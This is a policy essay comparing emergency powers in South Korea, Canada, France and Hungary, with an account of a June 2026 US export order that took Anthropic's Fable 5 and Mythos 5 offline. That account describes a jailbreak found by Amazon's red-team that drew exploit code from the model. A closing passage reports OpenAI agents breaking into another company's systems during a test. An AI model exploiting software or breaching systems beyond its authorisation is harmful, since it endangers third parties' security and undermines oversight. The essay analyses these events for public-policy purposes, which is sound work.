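In July 2025 the Assembly amended the Martial Law Act to bar soldiers and police from entering the Assembly during martial law without the Speaker's permission. The amendment also made it a crime to stop members from getting in. This should help an officer who wants to refuse such orders, since he can now point to a specific law, but it would do little to stop a commander who has already decided to ignore the constitution.

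Woo wanted a deeper change. Under Article 77, the Assembly's only power is to lift martial law, so martial law continues if members can't meet. In Woo's view, this limit "led to the notion of arresting the speaker and besieging the Assembly" (Lee, 2026, *Assembly speaker vows to reform 'outdated' Constitution with local election referendum*).

Six parties proposed a constitutional amendment that would have reversed this. Martial law would have lapsed at once if the Assembly voted against it, or if 48 hours passed without approval. A president would then have gained no legal advantage by locking lawmakers out. *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law* (Kim and Shim, 2026) reports that the amendment needed the votes of 191 of the 286 members then in office. It failed in May 2026 because Yoon's former party boycotted the vote.

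Constitutional revision is still under consideration. The ruling party set up a new task force on the constitution in September, after President Lee Jae-myung said he would not seek a second term (Son, 2026, *Ruling party revives push to revise constitution*). In November the new Speaker promised that the Assembly would lead the revision and that the changes would not allow Lee to run again (Park, 2026, *National Assembly to lead constitutional revision, speaker says*).

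The 48-hour rule guards well against a president who invents an emergency, but it could be dangerous in a real one. Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery, and if an attack scattered or killed the National Assembly members, the rule would end martial law two days later. A stand-in body like Germany's Joint Committee would be a sensible addition.

### How the two cases compare

South Korea's Assembly voted two and a half hours after the declaration, while Canada's Commons took a week and its courts took years. Neither country's review delayed the executive's first actions. A vote within three hours would be fast enough for almost any epidemic.

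But the speed of review depended on how easy the question was. Members in Seoul needed no secret evidence to know that the country was not at war. In Ottawa the answer depended on what police and intelligence officers knew, how they judged the risk of violence and what a definition borrowed from another law meant, and it is still in dispute after four years. A hidden or unfamiliar threat to humanity's survival would be much more like the Canadian case, with far more at stake and less time to argue.

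If the Canadian courts are right, the government restricted protests without good legal grounds, but the mistake did fairly little harm. Banks froze a few hundred accounts, most of them only for days. The Act's narrow powers and short duration limited the harm even though the main legal check came late. South Korea's six hours of martial law did much more damage. The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon's 7-year jail sentence* describes a plunging stock market and startled allies. The country also came close to losing its democracy and spent the next six months without a settled leader.

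Both systems depended on people behaving well, though Canada's did so less. Canada relied on ministers to give up their powers once the streets were clear, and its members of Parliament could vote without facing soldiers. South Korea relied on legislators who would climb a fence at night and on officers who would stall their own commanders. The officers' protection would disappear if AI systems replaced them. South Korea can end its reliance on the legislators by adding the 48-hour rule to its constitution. It has no comparable way to end its reliance on the officers, because whether a president can ignore an expired declaration still depends on whether soldiers keep obeying him.

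## France after 2015 and Hungary in 2020: powers that outlast the emergency

Legislators in Seoul had to get past soldiers to end the emergency, but those in France after 2015 and Hungary after 2020 could vote freely and kept choosing to continue theirs. France's emergency lasted almost two years, and before it ended, Parliament moved several emergency powers into ordinary law. Hungary's government ruled by decree for most of six years, until it lost an election.

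### France's six extensions

On the night of 13 November 2015, Islamic State attackers killed 130 people in and around Paris. President François Hollande's cabinet declared a state of emergency from midnight, under a 1955 law written for the war in Algeria. The law allows a state of emergency when there is imminent danger from serious breaches of public order, or when there is a public calamity. Under it, the interior minister could put people under house arrest, and the prefects, who represent the state in each department, could order searches of homes by day or night without a judge's warrant. Officials could also ban demonstrations and close meeting places.

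The cabinet could keep the emergency going for only twelve days without an act of Parliament. This makes the French sunset clause much stronger than the American one, though Parliament passed six acts extending the emergency.

| Extension law | Due to end | National Assembly vote | Searches without a warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2015 | February 2016 | 551–6 | Yes |
| 19 February 2016 | May 2016 | 212–31 | Yes |
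| 20 May 2016 | July 2016 | 46–20 | No |
| 21 July 2016 | January 2017 | 489–26 | Yes |
| 19 December 2016 | July 2017 | 288–32 | Yes |
| 11 July 2017 | 1 November 2017 | 137–13 | Yes |

The emergency was winding down by the summer of 2016. The third extension covered the European football championship and the Tour de France, and dropped the power to search. On 14 July, Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Within a week Parliament had restored the power to search and, as Revue Politique et Parlementaire reports, the Assembly had lengthened the extension to six months.

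The fifth extension had a different purpose. By law, the emergency would have lapsed 15 days after the government resigned, a rule meant to keep an emergency from outliving the government that declared it. French governments resign after a presidential election, and one was due in 2017. The deputy Didier Paris (2017) explains in *Rapport sur le projet de loi prorogeant l'application de la loi* that Parliament wanted to prevent the lapse and to protect the election period, which terrorists might target.

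Parliament dealt with the extensions quickly. The Sénat's *Projet de loi prorogeant l'application de la loi n° 55-385* (2016) records that the second was debated for 2 hours and 22 minutes, with four amendments. The legal scholar Hennette-Vauchez (2018) found in *La France sous état d'urgence (14 novembre 2015-1er novembre 2017)* that Parliament often passed an extension within about 48 hours, after a single reading in each chamber. Only 150 of the Assembly's 577 members voted on the last one, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du jeudi 06 juillet 2017* (2017), and some opponents complained that they had no time to vote.

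No one independently checked whether the danger persisted. According to Hennette-Vauchez, the government would say that the threat remained high, and the Conseil d'État, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, would agree based on what the government had told it. Members of Parliament would then cite the Conseil d'État's opinion as a reason not to examine the question themselves, so their approval also rested on the government's evidence.

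Requiring larger majorities would not have helped. The Senate approved the sixth extension by 312 votes to 22, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du jeudi 06 juillet 2017* (2017). About 90% of all senators voted for it, more than even Ackerman's escalating majority would have required.

### What the searches and house arrests yielded

By 30 June 2017, prefects had ordered about 4,500 searches, which led the Paris prosecutor to open 30 cases for terrorist conspiracy. Didier Paris calls the judicial results relatively limited but argues that the number of cases understates the value of the searches, because the police also used them to clear up suspicions and unsettle extremist networks. Some searches uncovered other crimes. According to the Assemblée nationale, 3,320 searches in the first three months led to 394 arrests and the seizure of 560 weapons.

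Police carried out nearly half of the searches in the first twelve days, before the cabinet's own power would have run out, and almost three-quarters in the first three months. During the fifth extension, they carried out fewer than one a day. Even if the searches were very useful at first, that is weak evidence that the emergency needed to last two years.

House arrest followed a similar pattern, partly for a legal reason. The minister signed 708 orders against 439 people. In December 2015 the Constitutional Council ruled that when Parliament extended the emergency, existing house arrests could continue only if the minister renewed them. At the end of the first extension, 268 orders were in force. Over the next three months he signed only 72, counting both renewals and any orders against new people, so at least 196 of the 268 lapsed.

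This was probably the most effective time limit in the French system, because officials had to find a reason to confine a particular person before they could extend a house arrest. Votes to extend the emergency itself concerned a general threat, which few legislators dared to dismiss.

The government also used emergency powers against people who had nothing to do with terrorism. Before the climate conference in Paris that December, it put climate activists under house arrest. The Conseil d'État allowed this, ruling that the 1955 law required no link between the reason for the emergency and the reason for an individual order. Hennette-Vauchez also cites bans on demonstrations and orders used to clear the migrant camp at Calais.

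Courts corrected some of this. In the early months, people filed about 170 challenges. Judges suspended ten measures and annulled one, and the minister withdrew 32, according to Revue Politique et Parlementaire. The Constitutional Council struck down several provisions. One had let police copy computer data during a search without a judge's approval, and Parliament then wrote a new version of it. Judges also had to rely heavily on unsigned, undated intelligence notes, which are hard to disprove.

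It is still unclear how many attacks the state of emergency prevented. Neither the Nice attack nor a quiet month could prove whether it worked, because no one knows how many attacks there would have been without it. Terra Nova (2018), a French think tank, argued that the public should not have to rely on official figures for attacks avoided, and wanted stronger parliamentary oversight. France had made a start in November 2015, when it began requiring the government to inform both chambers of emergency measures without delay.

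### How emergency powers became ordinary law

France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017. Two days earlier, a new statute had given officials permanent versions of several of its powers. The statute let them set up security zones around events, close places of worship, restrict where a person may go, and search homes.

The new powers were narrower. Officials could use them only to prevent terrorism, a judge had to approve each search, and people under restriction could still move around at least their own municipality. In principle, this was a sensible way to deal with a lasting danger.

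But Parliament passed the statute while the emergency was in force, and the government presented the statute and the end of the emergency as a package. This put pressure on members who wanted the emergency to end to accept the statute. They were also comparing it with two years of emergency rule, which would have made almost any law look mild. Hennette-Vauchez notes that some people who were under house arrest on 30 October received orders under the new law on 1 or 2 November. The statute's main powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament postponed the expiry and then made the powers permanent in July 2021.

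In *Permanent Emergency*, Johnson treats France as an example of an "exit problem", in which constitutions specify in detail how an emergency begins but say very little about how it must end. This only partly describes France, where the law set an end date every time. The time limits forced six public votes, allowed Parliament to drop the searches for two months, and ended most of the early house arrests. But they could not make legislators willing to end the emergency and risk being blamed for the next attack.

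Some changes needed no vote. A few days after the November attacks, the head of the national police let officers carry their weapons off duty for the duration of the emergency. In July 2016 a ministerial order made this permanent. The rule then no longer depended on the emergency, so a sunset clause for the emergency could not end it.

### Hungary's act with no end date

Hungary's constitution let the cabinet declare a "state of danger" and issue decrees that overrode acts of parliament. Each decree lapsed after 15 days unless parliament agreed to extend it. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's cabinet declared a state of danger over Covid-19 on 11 March 2020.

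On 30 March parliament passed Act XII by 137 votes to 53. The act extended the cabinet's emergency decrees, including ones it had not yet written, until the end of the state of danger, which only the cabinet could declare. The decrees had to be necessary and proportionate for fighting the epidemic, but the act set no expiry date for the power. Opposition parties had offered to support the bill if it included a 90-day limit. The act also suspended by-elections and referendums and introduced prison sentences of up to five years for spreading falsehoods that hampered the response.

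The government replied that the act did have a limit, because parliament was still sitting and could withdraw its authorisation at any time. This was legally correct, but Orbán's alliance of Fidesz and the Christian Democrats held 133 of the 199 seats. Even if a simple majority was enough to withdraw the authorisation, 34 alliance members would have had to vote against their own prime minister, along with every member outside the alliance. By-elections were suspended, so voters couldn't change the balance of seats.

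Act XII also shifted the burden of winning votes from the government to the opposition. Under the 15-day rule, a decree lapsed unless parliament voted to extend it, but under the act it stayed in force unless parliament voted to end it.

Some of the decrees had little to do with medicine. The cabinet halved state funding for political parties and took vehicle tax revenue from local councils. It also took the business tax paid by a Samsung factory from Göd, a town with an opposition mayor, and gave it to a county assembly that Fidesz controlled. The government said it needed the money for the pandemic response and the economy. Police detained at least two people for some hours over critical Facebook posts but did not prosecute them.

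The predictions of a permanent dictatorship were wrong, at least about Act XII. Parliament voted unanimously on 16 June to repeal it, and the state of danger ended two days later, less than 90 days after the act took effect. Ministers said their critics owed them an apology.

On the day of the repeal, however, parliament passed a second law. It let the cabinet declare a health emergency for six months at a time, on the advice of the chief medical officer, and renew it without a parliamentary vote. The powers were narrower than those under Act XII but still included restrictions on movement and business.

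### From the pandemic to the war in Ukraine

In November 2020, during the second wave of Covid-19, the cabinet declared another state of danger. This time parliament limited its authorisation to 90 days, but it kept extending the emergency until the end of May 2022. On 24 May 2022 parliament amended the constitution to allow a state of danger because of a war or humanitarian disaster in a neighbouring country, and Orbán declared one the same day, citing the war in Ukraine. Opposition politicians objected that the government wanted to avoid consulting parliament on important questions, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Magyar cancels state of emergency in Hungary* (2026).

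From then on parliament renewed the emergency about every six months. The Polish news site Interia's *Koniec po siedmiu latach* describes the renewals as routine and reports that the decrees came to cover matters unrelated to the official grounds. A constitutional change that took effect in November 2022 required two-thirds of the members present to approve each extension. Fidesz and its ally had enough seats to do this without opposition votes, having won 135 of the 199 that spring, slightly more than two-thirds.

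The governing majority therefore turned out to matter more than the missing end date, which caused most of the outcry in 2020. The emergency with no end date lasted 14 weeks, while the later ones, all with end dates, ran for five and a half years almost without a break.

An election finally ended Hungary's emergency powers. On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán after 16 years in power. The last extension was due to expire on 13 May, and the outgoing government had not planned for losing, so between 150 and 160 decrees would have lapsed on one day. They covered subjects from food prices to security, and some were secret. *Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026) gives a higher count, more than 170, for the war emergency as a whole. Magyar at first considered asking for an extension to the end of May. Instead, the new parliament's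 first decision, on 9 May, was to pass an act turning the most important decrees into statutes.

Even a government that had campaigned against Orbán found it risky to let his emergency expire. The longer a country runs on emergency decrees, the more ordinary life depends on them, and the easier it is to argue for another renewal. A law could reduce this problem by requiring the cabinet to introduce a normal bill within a few months for any decree it wants to keep.

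As of late 2026, Hungary is no longer under a state of danger. Some emergency measures remain in ordinary law, including limits on retailers' profit margins and some wider police powers, according to the tabloid Kurir's *MAĐAR UKINUO VANREDNO STANJE KOJE JE UVELA ORBANOVA VLADA!* (2026). According to the European Commission's 2026 report on the rule of law, the new government did not extend the emergency, which the previous government had used to override acts of parliament (EconoTimes' *Hungary Ends Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (2026)). An EU procedure that began in 2018 over the risk of a serious breach of the Union's values is still open.

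### Do emergencies damage democracy, and do they save lives?

The French and Hungarian emergencies are famous partly because they lasted so long, so these two cases may not be typical. Studies of many countries can show whether they are.

In *Autocratization by Decree*, Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney compared 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found, using a statistical model, that democratic decline was 75% more likely when a state of emergency was in force. This is a relative increase. If, hypothetically, four in a hundred democracies declined in a normal year, about seven in a hundred would decline in a year of emergency.

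It is hard to tell whether declaring an emergency causes democratic decline. A war or an economic collapse can lead a government to declare an emergency and can also weaken democracy directly. A leader who already intends to entrench himself has an extra reason to declare one. Researchers can adjust for wars and recessions, but not easily for leaders' intentions. There is therefore good evidence that emergencies predict democratic decline, but weaker evidence that they cause it.

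Covid-19 offered a better comparison, because almost every country faced the same threat at once. V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy, tracked the responses of 144 countries during 2020. Its researchers checked each government's measures against international law for violations such as emergency measures without a time limit, restrictions on the legislature or the media, discrimination, and abusive enforcement. They found major violations in nine democracies and moderate ones in 23, as well as major or moderate violations in 55 autocracies. Most democracies therefore got through the first year without serious abuse.

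In *Pandemic Backsliding* (2021), Amanda Edgell and colleagues used these data and found no sign that the violations went along with fewer deaths. Two problems could bias this comparison in opposite directions. Governments that silence journalists may also hide deaths, which would make violations look more useful than they were. But governments with worse outbreaks may take harsher measures, which would hide a real benefit.

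The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt score constitutions by how easily the executive can declare an emergency and how much power it gains by doing so. They found that governments declare emergencies more often where the constitution gives the executive more power for doing so. In a study of terrorism, they found that governments were less likely to declare an emergency in an election year, that repression generally increased after a declaration, and that countries already under an emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks. France kept its emergency because it expected more attacks, so the attacks that followed do not show that the emergency was useless.

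In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt compared deaths from natural disasters across countries, adjusting for each disaster's severity. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power, and the effect was larger where an emergency was easier to declare. They think the most likely explanation is that some governments use a disaster as a pretext to gain power instead of concentrating on relief.

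An earthquake can't change a constitution written decades earlier, so cause and effect are easier to separate in this study than in the others. But countries with weak public services or a violent history may have written stronger emergency powers for that reason, and may also be worse at rescuing people. The direction of the result is therefore more useful than its exact size.

None of these studies found that stronger emergency powers were associated with fewer deaths, but emergency measures may still save lives. Seth Flaxman and colleagues (2020) used an epidemic model to estimate that lockdowns and other restrictions prevented about three million deaths in 11 European countries by early May 2020. They attributed the fall in infections to government measures, although people were also changing their behaviour voluntarily. *Did Lockdown Work?* (Bjørnskov, 2021) compared weekly death rates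 in 24 European countries and found no clear link between death rates and the strictness of lockdowns. Even if Flaxman and colleagues are right, a government can close schools and ban gatherings under an ordinary health law, as Germany did, without weakening its parliament or the press.

It is uncertain how far this evidence applies to an existential threat. The disasters in these studies were mostly local, and Covid-19 killed a small share of those it infected. A government facing a much deadlier pathogen might need powers that made no difference in 2020. But anyone who claims that wider powers will save more lives should have to explain why the next crisis would differ from the ones studied.

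### The UN's Emergency Platform

National emergency laws apply only within a country's own borders, and governments coordinated poorly with each other during Covid-19. In March 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an Emergency Platform for "complex global shocks", meaning crises that disrupt many countries and many parts of life at once. His examples included pandemics, the release of a dangerous biological agent, large cyberattacks, and unforeseen events.

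The General Assembly would give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene the platform when a shock was large enough. He would first consult the Assembly's president and the most affected countries, among others. Governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and outside experts would then meet and make specific commitments to help. The platform would operate for a fixed period, which he could extend if necessary, and it would not become a permanent body.

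This was a very modest request compared with national emergency powers. The Secretary-General could have called people to a meeting but could not have ordered them to do anything. There was little risk that the power would become entrenched, and the more likely failure was that governments would attend and promise little. The case for the platform was that it would save time, because the Secretary-General would not have had to negotiate who should meet, and on whose authority, after the crisis had begun.

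Several governments nevertheless worried about their sovereignty, or about overlap with the Security Council and the World Health Organization. In September 2024 the member states adopted the Pact for the Future, an agreement on reforming international cooperation, in which they promised a stronger response to complex global shocks. But they did not give Guterres the standing authority he had requested. They asked him to consider how to improve the UN's response within his existing authority and in consultation with them.

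## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

When officials in Washington decided in June 2026 that an AI model was dangerous, they had no law for switching one off, whereas France and Hungary already had emergency laws when their crises began. The officials instead used export controls, which keep sensitive American technology from foreign adversaries. About a day after the first warning, the AI company Anthropic had withdrawn its two newest models from all customers worldwide. Both were back within three weeks, and no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

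### From the warning to the withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Fable 5 ran behind classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin.

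Amazon is one of Anthropic's main investors and supplies it with computing power. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report that Amazon's researchers were stress-testing Fable 5 that week and got the model to point out security flaws in software. The prompt was essentially "fix this code", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

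Most of the timeline comes from Anthropic's posts and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which drew on sources on both sides.

| Time (US Eastern) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June, evening | Amazon warns senior officials | Unnamed sources |
| 12 June, morning | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model | An official |
| 12 June, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat | A source at Anthropic |
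| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter | Anthropic's statement; the letter is public |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Press reports |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again | A second letter |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Anthropic's statement; press reports |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Anthropic's statement; press reports |

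In a letter of 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person, anywhere. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Bloomberg obtained the letter, and News Times published Bloomberg's report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

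The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone.

### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers, gave the government's case on X the next day, Tom's Hardware reports. He said a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that opened up the hacking abilities of Mythos. Sacks said officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. By Sacks's account, they then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic fixed the jailbreak.

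Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. In the post quoted by New Kerala (2026), he wrote that the company had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation, so it could hardly call a jailbreak of the model minor. Axios reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials to raise the alarm.

Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. It argued that no developer can yet prevent all jailbreaks, so applying the same standard would stop almost every new release. But it accepted that the government should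 be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

Both sides say that before the letter arrived, Anthropic faced a demand to take the models down and did not comply, but they differ over how much the company knew. The company's source told Axios that at 1 pm officials gave no details of the threat. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that Amodei told officials during the calls that the problem was limited and specific, so he must have known roughly what it was at some point that day.

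It is harder to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has advised the government, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the official response seemed "way out of line" with it. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong. This evidence favours Anthropic, but nearly all of it reached the public through the company, which also gave Moussouris the report.

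The government has published much less, and *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that it disclosed no specific national-security finding. Officials may have known more than they said. Nolan (2026) mentions reports that officials were also worried about unauthorised Chinese access, which would be a better reason for an export order than a prompt about fixing code.

Some observers suspected a grudge because Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon over a blacklisting. A judge later found that the blacklisting was unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. An official told Axios that the government had singled out Anthropic's models because no others were as capable. That could be true, but nobody outside the government could check it because there was no published standard.

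In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the less common position that there was no jailbreak, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down when officials asked. In his view, a government that claims an emergency deserves some deference at first, and people can examine its reasons afterwards. This is sensible if the pause is short and the examination really happens.

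### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control office, uses these letters to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. They take effect at once, without public notice or comment. BIS has regularly used them to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

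Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. It is not obvious from either provision why a programmer from Canada should need a licence.

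The larger dispute is about what counts as an export. When someone in Toronto types a question into Fable 5, the model stays on the servers that run it and only the answer is sent to Toronto. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export.

A different rule covers foreigners who are already in the United States. If a company reveals controlled technology or source code to one of them, the rule counts this as a "deemed export" to the country the person comes from. Handing over a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would probably count, but ordinary users never see the weights.

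Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds two arguments against Commerce. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with enough effort.

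Commerce could answer that access to a model may give away part of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained of this. Commerce could also answer that a single reply might count as controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include instructions for a cyberattack.

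The distillation argument is weak because it would also justify restricting object code, where the rules already allow a similar risk. The argument about replies is better, but it would support a ban only on particular kinds of answer, whereas Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. Commerce therefore had a reasonable case for controlling the weights but a weak one for controlling ordinary use, which was what mattered to nearly everyone affected.

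### What the executive order of 2 June did and did not authorise

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary arrangement within 60 days. Under this arrangement, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking abilities.

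The section on this arrangement states that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that administration officials nevertheless complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order. The complaint is legally weak because the arrangement was voluntary and agencies had until 1 August to design it. A source close to the company also told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection.

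But the executive order did not protect Anthropic either, because another section preserves every power that agencies already have by statute, including Commerce's power over exports. The new arrangement of 2 June required no licence, but the government could still demand one on 12 June under a different law.

### Other powers the government might have used

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), Bullock and his co-authors surveyed the laws that the American government could already apply to AI. They ranked export controls among the most promising, but thought that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. The main alternatives to export controls cover different things, and Congress wrote none of them to stop an AI model.

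| Power | What it reaches | Difficulty in stopping a model |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Priority for defence orders, allocation of materials and facilities, information from industry | Congress wrote it to get things produced |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act | Radio stations in a proclaimed emergency; wire communications in a war or threat of war | A data centre would have to count as a communications facility |
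| Consumer protection law | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Cases usually take months or years |
| Conditions on federal funding | Companies that want federal money | A company can give up the money |
| Atomic Energy Act | Information about nuclear weapons and materials | It covers only a small part of what a model can do |

The Defense Production Act is probably the most flexible of these. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that it contains many separate powers beyond commandeering factories. National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* shows that the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. A threat to power grids could therefore fall within it. President Biden used the act in 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models. A president might try to stop a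 model by directing its computing power elsewhere, but that reading of the act would be about as strained as Lutnick's reading of "export".

Section 706 sounds more like a kill switch, since it lets a president close communications facilities. But using it could disconnect many people who have nothing to do with the model. A May 2026 analysis in Lawfare quickly dismissed the idea that a president could require the vetting of new models under Section 706 or under IEEPA, the emergency sanctions law. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", so it might not cover a model's answers.

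### What speed gained and what improvisation cost

The order took effect very quickly. Amazon called on Thursday evening, and users had lost access by about 10 pm on Friday. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, the government would have cut off attackers while few of them knew the technique. The pressure also led Anthropic to promise the government earlier access to future models and to train a new classifier. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

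A government can also largely undo the withdrawal of a model, but the withdrawal still does some harm. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend their systems lost it for two weeks, and competitors could gain an advantage over businesses that had built products on Fable 5.

The order's legal trigger was its weakest part. The regulation requires an unacceptable risk involving foreign military intelligence, but Lutnick did not have to give any facts showing such a risk, even confidentially to Anthropic. The company had to work out from conversations what it was supposed to fix.

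Lutnick signed the order alone, but other senior people were involved. Digital Today, relaying a Politico report, describes an emergency meeting that included the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff. No independent technical body had to confirm that Amazon's finding was serious.

The order was both too narrow and too broad. As written, it let any American attacker keep using Fable 5, and that gap closed only because Anthropic could not separate American users from others. The order also barred some of the company's own researchers, who, Rozenshtein warned, might have been needed to repair the safeguards. It would have been little use against a loss of control, because an AI system that its operators can't stop may be running entirely inside an American data centre, with no export to block.

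It was also unclear what would end the order. Sacks wanted to lift it when Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. But an official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own systems, something Anthropic could do nothing about.

The 26 June letter was also open-ended. It allowed Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, but left Fable 5 restricted. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The controls ended four days later, after 18 days. A two-week sunset clause would have forced Lutnick to justify the order in writing or let it lapse.

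The order also influenced companies it did not cover. In late June OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, delayed the general release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Perez notes that OpenAI complied under protest and that the delay rested on voluntary agreements. But the request was harder to refuse because the government had just taken a competitor's product offline. One person told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", which the executive order had avoided creating. A bill introduced in July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the government an explicit power instead.

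### The lawsuit, the questions from Congress and the November rule

Anthropic complied with the order and did not challenge it in court. Its customer Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. The company called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute.

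Legion dropped the case soon after the government lifted the controls, so the legal question remains open (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The export statute exempts these decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, which leaves future challengers only narrower claims, such as that Commerce acted outside its authority. American courts also usually decline to rule on an order that is no longer in effect, so a government can keep a doubtful emergency power available by withdrawing each order before a judge rules on it.

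The courts had little time to question the order, but on 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about it. Rep. Liccardo's office published their letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). The members asked what tests supported the order, whether other public models had the same abilities, and who could decide to restore access and by what criteria. They also asked whether Commerce had skipped a consultation that the statute requires before it controls an emerging technology. They requested answers by 26 June, but a letter from four members cannot compel a reply or suspend an order.

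In November 2026 Commerce extended its controls on remote access. A new BIS rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule covers chips and servers but not the use of a model, so it does not settle whether the June order was lawful.

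The new rule rests on a similarly broad view of Commerce's powers. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use, apparently because its supporters thought existing law did not cover it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bill has not become law and that BIS's authority for parts of the new rule is therefore unclear. The rule also lets BIS send "is informed" letters about chips bound for such data centres, which gives Commerce another way to restrict AI one company at a time.

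## Proposed powers to shut down AI systems: the US bill and the UK amendment

In June 2026 the US government stretched export law to take two AI models offline because it had no law for the purpose. A bill in Congress would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow or stop its own AI system. A British amendment would have let ministers shut down AI systems or the data centres that run them. By late November 2026 the bill was still in committee, and the British government had rejected the amendment. Neither would clearly have covered that summer's best-known incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

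### What would trigger an American order

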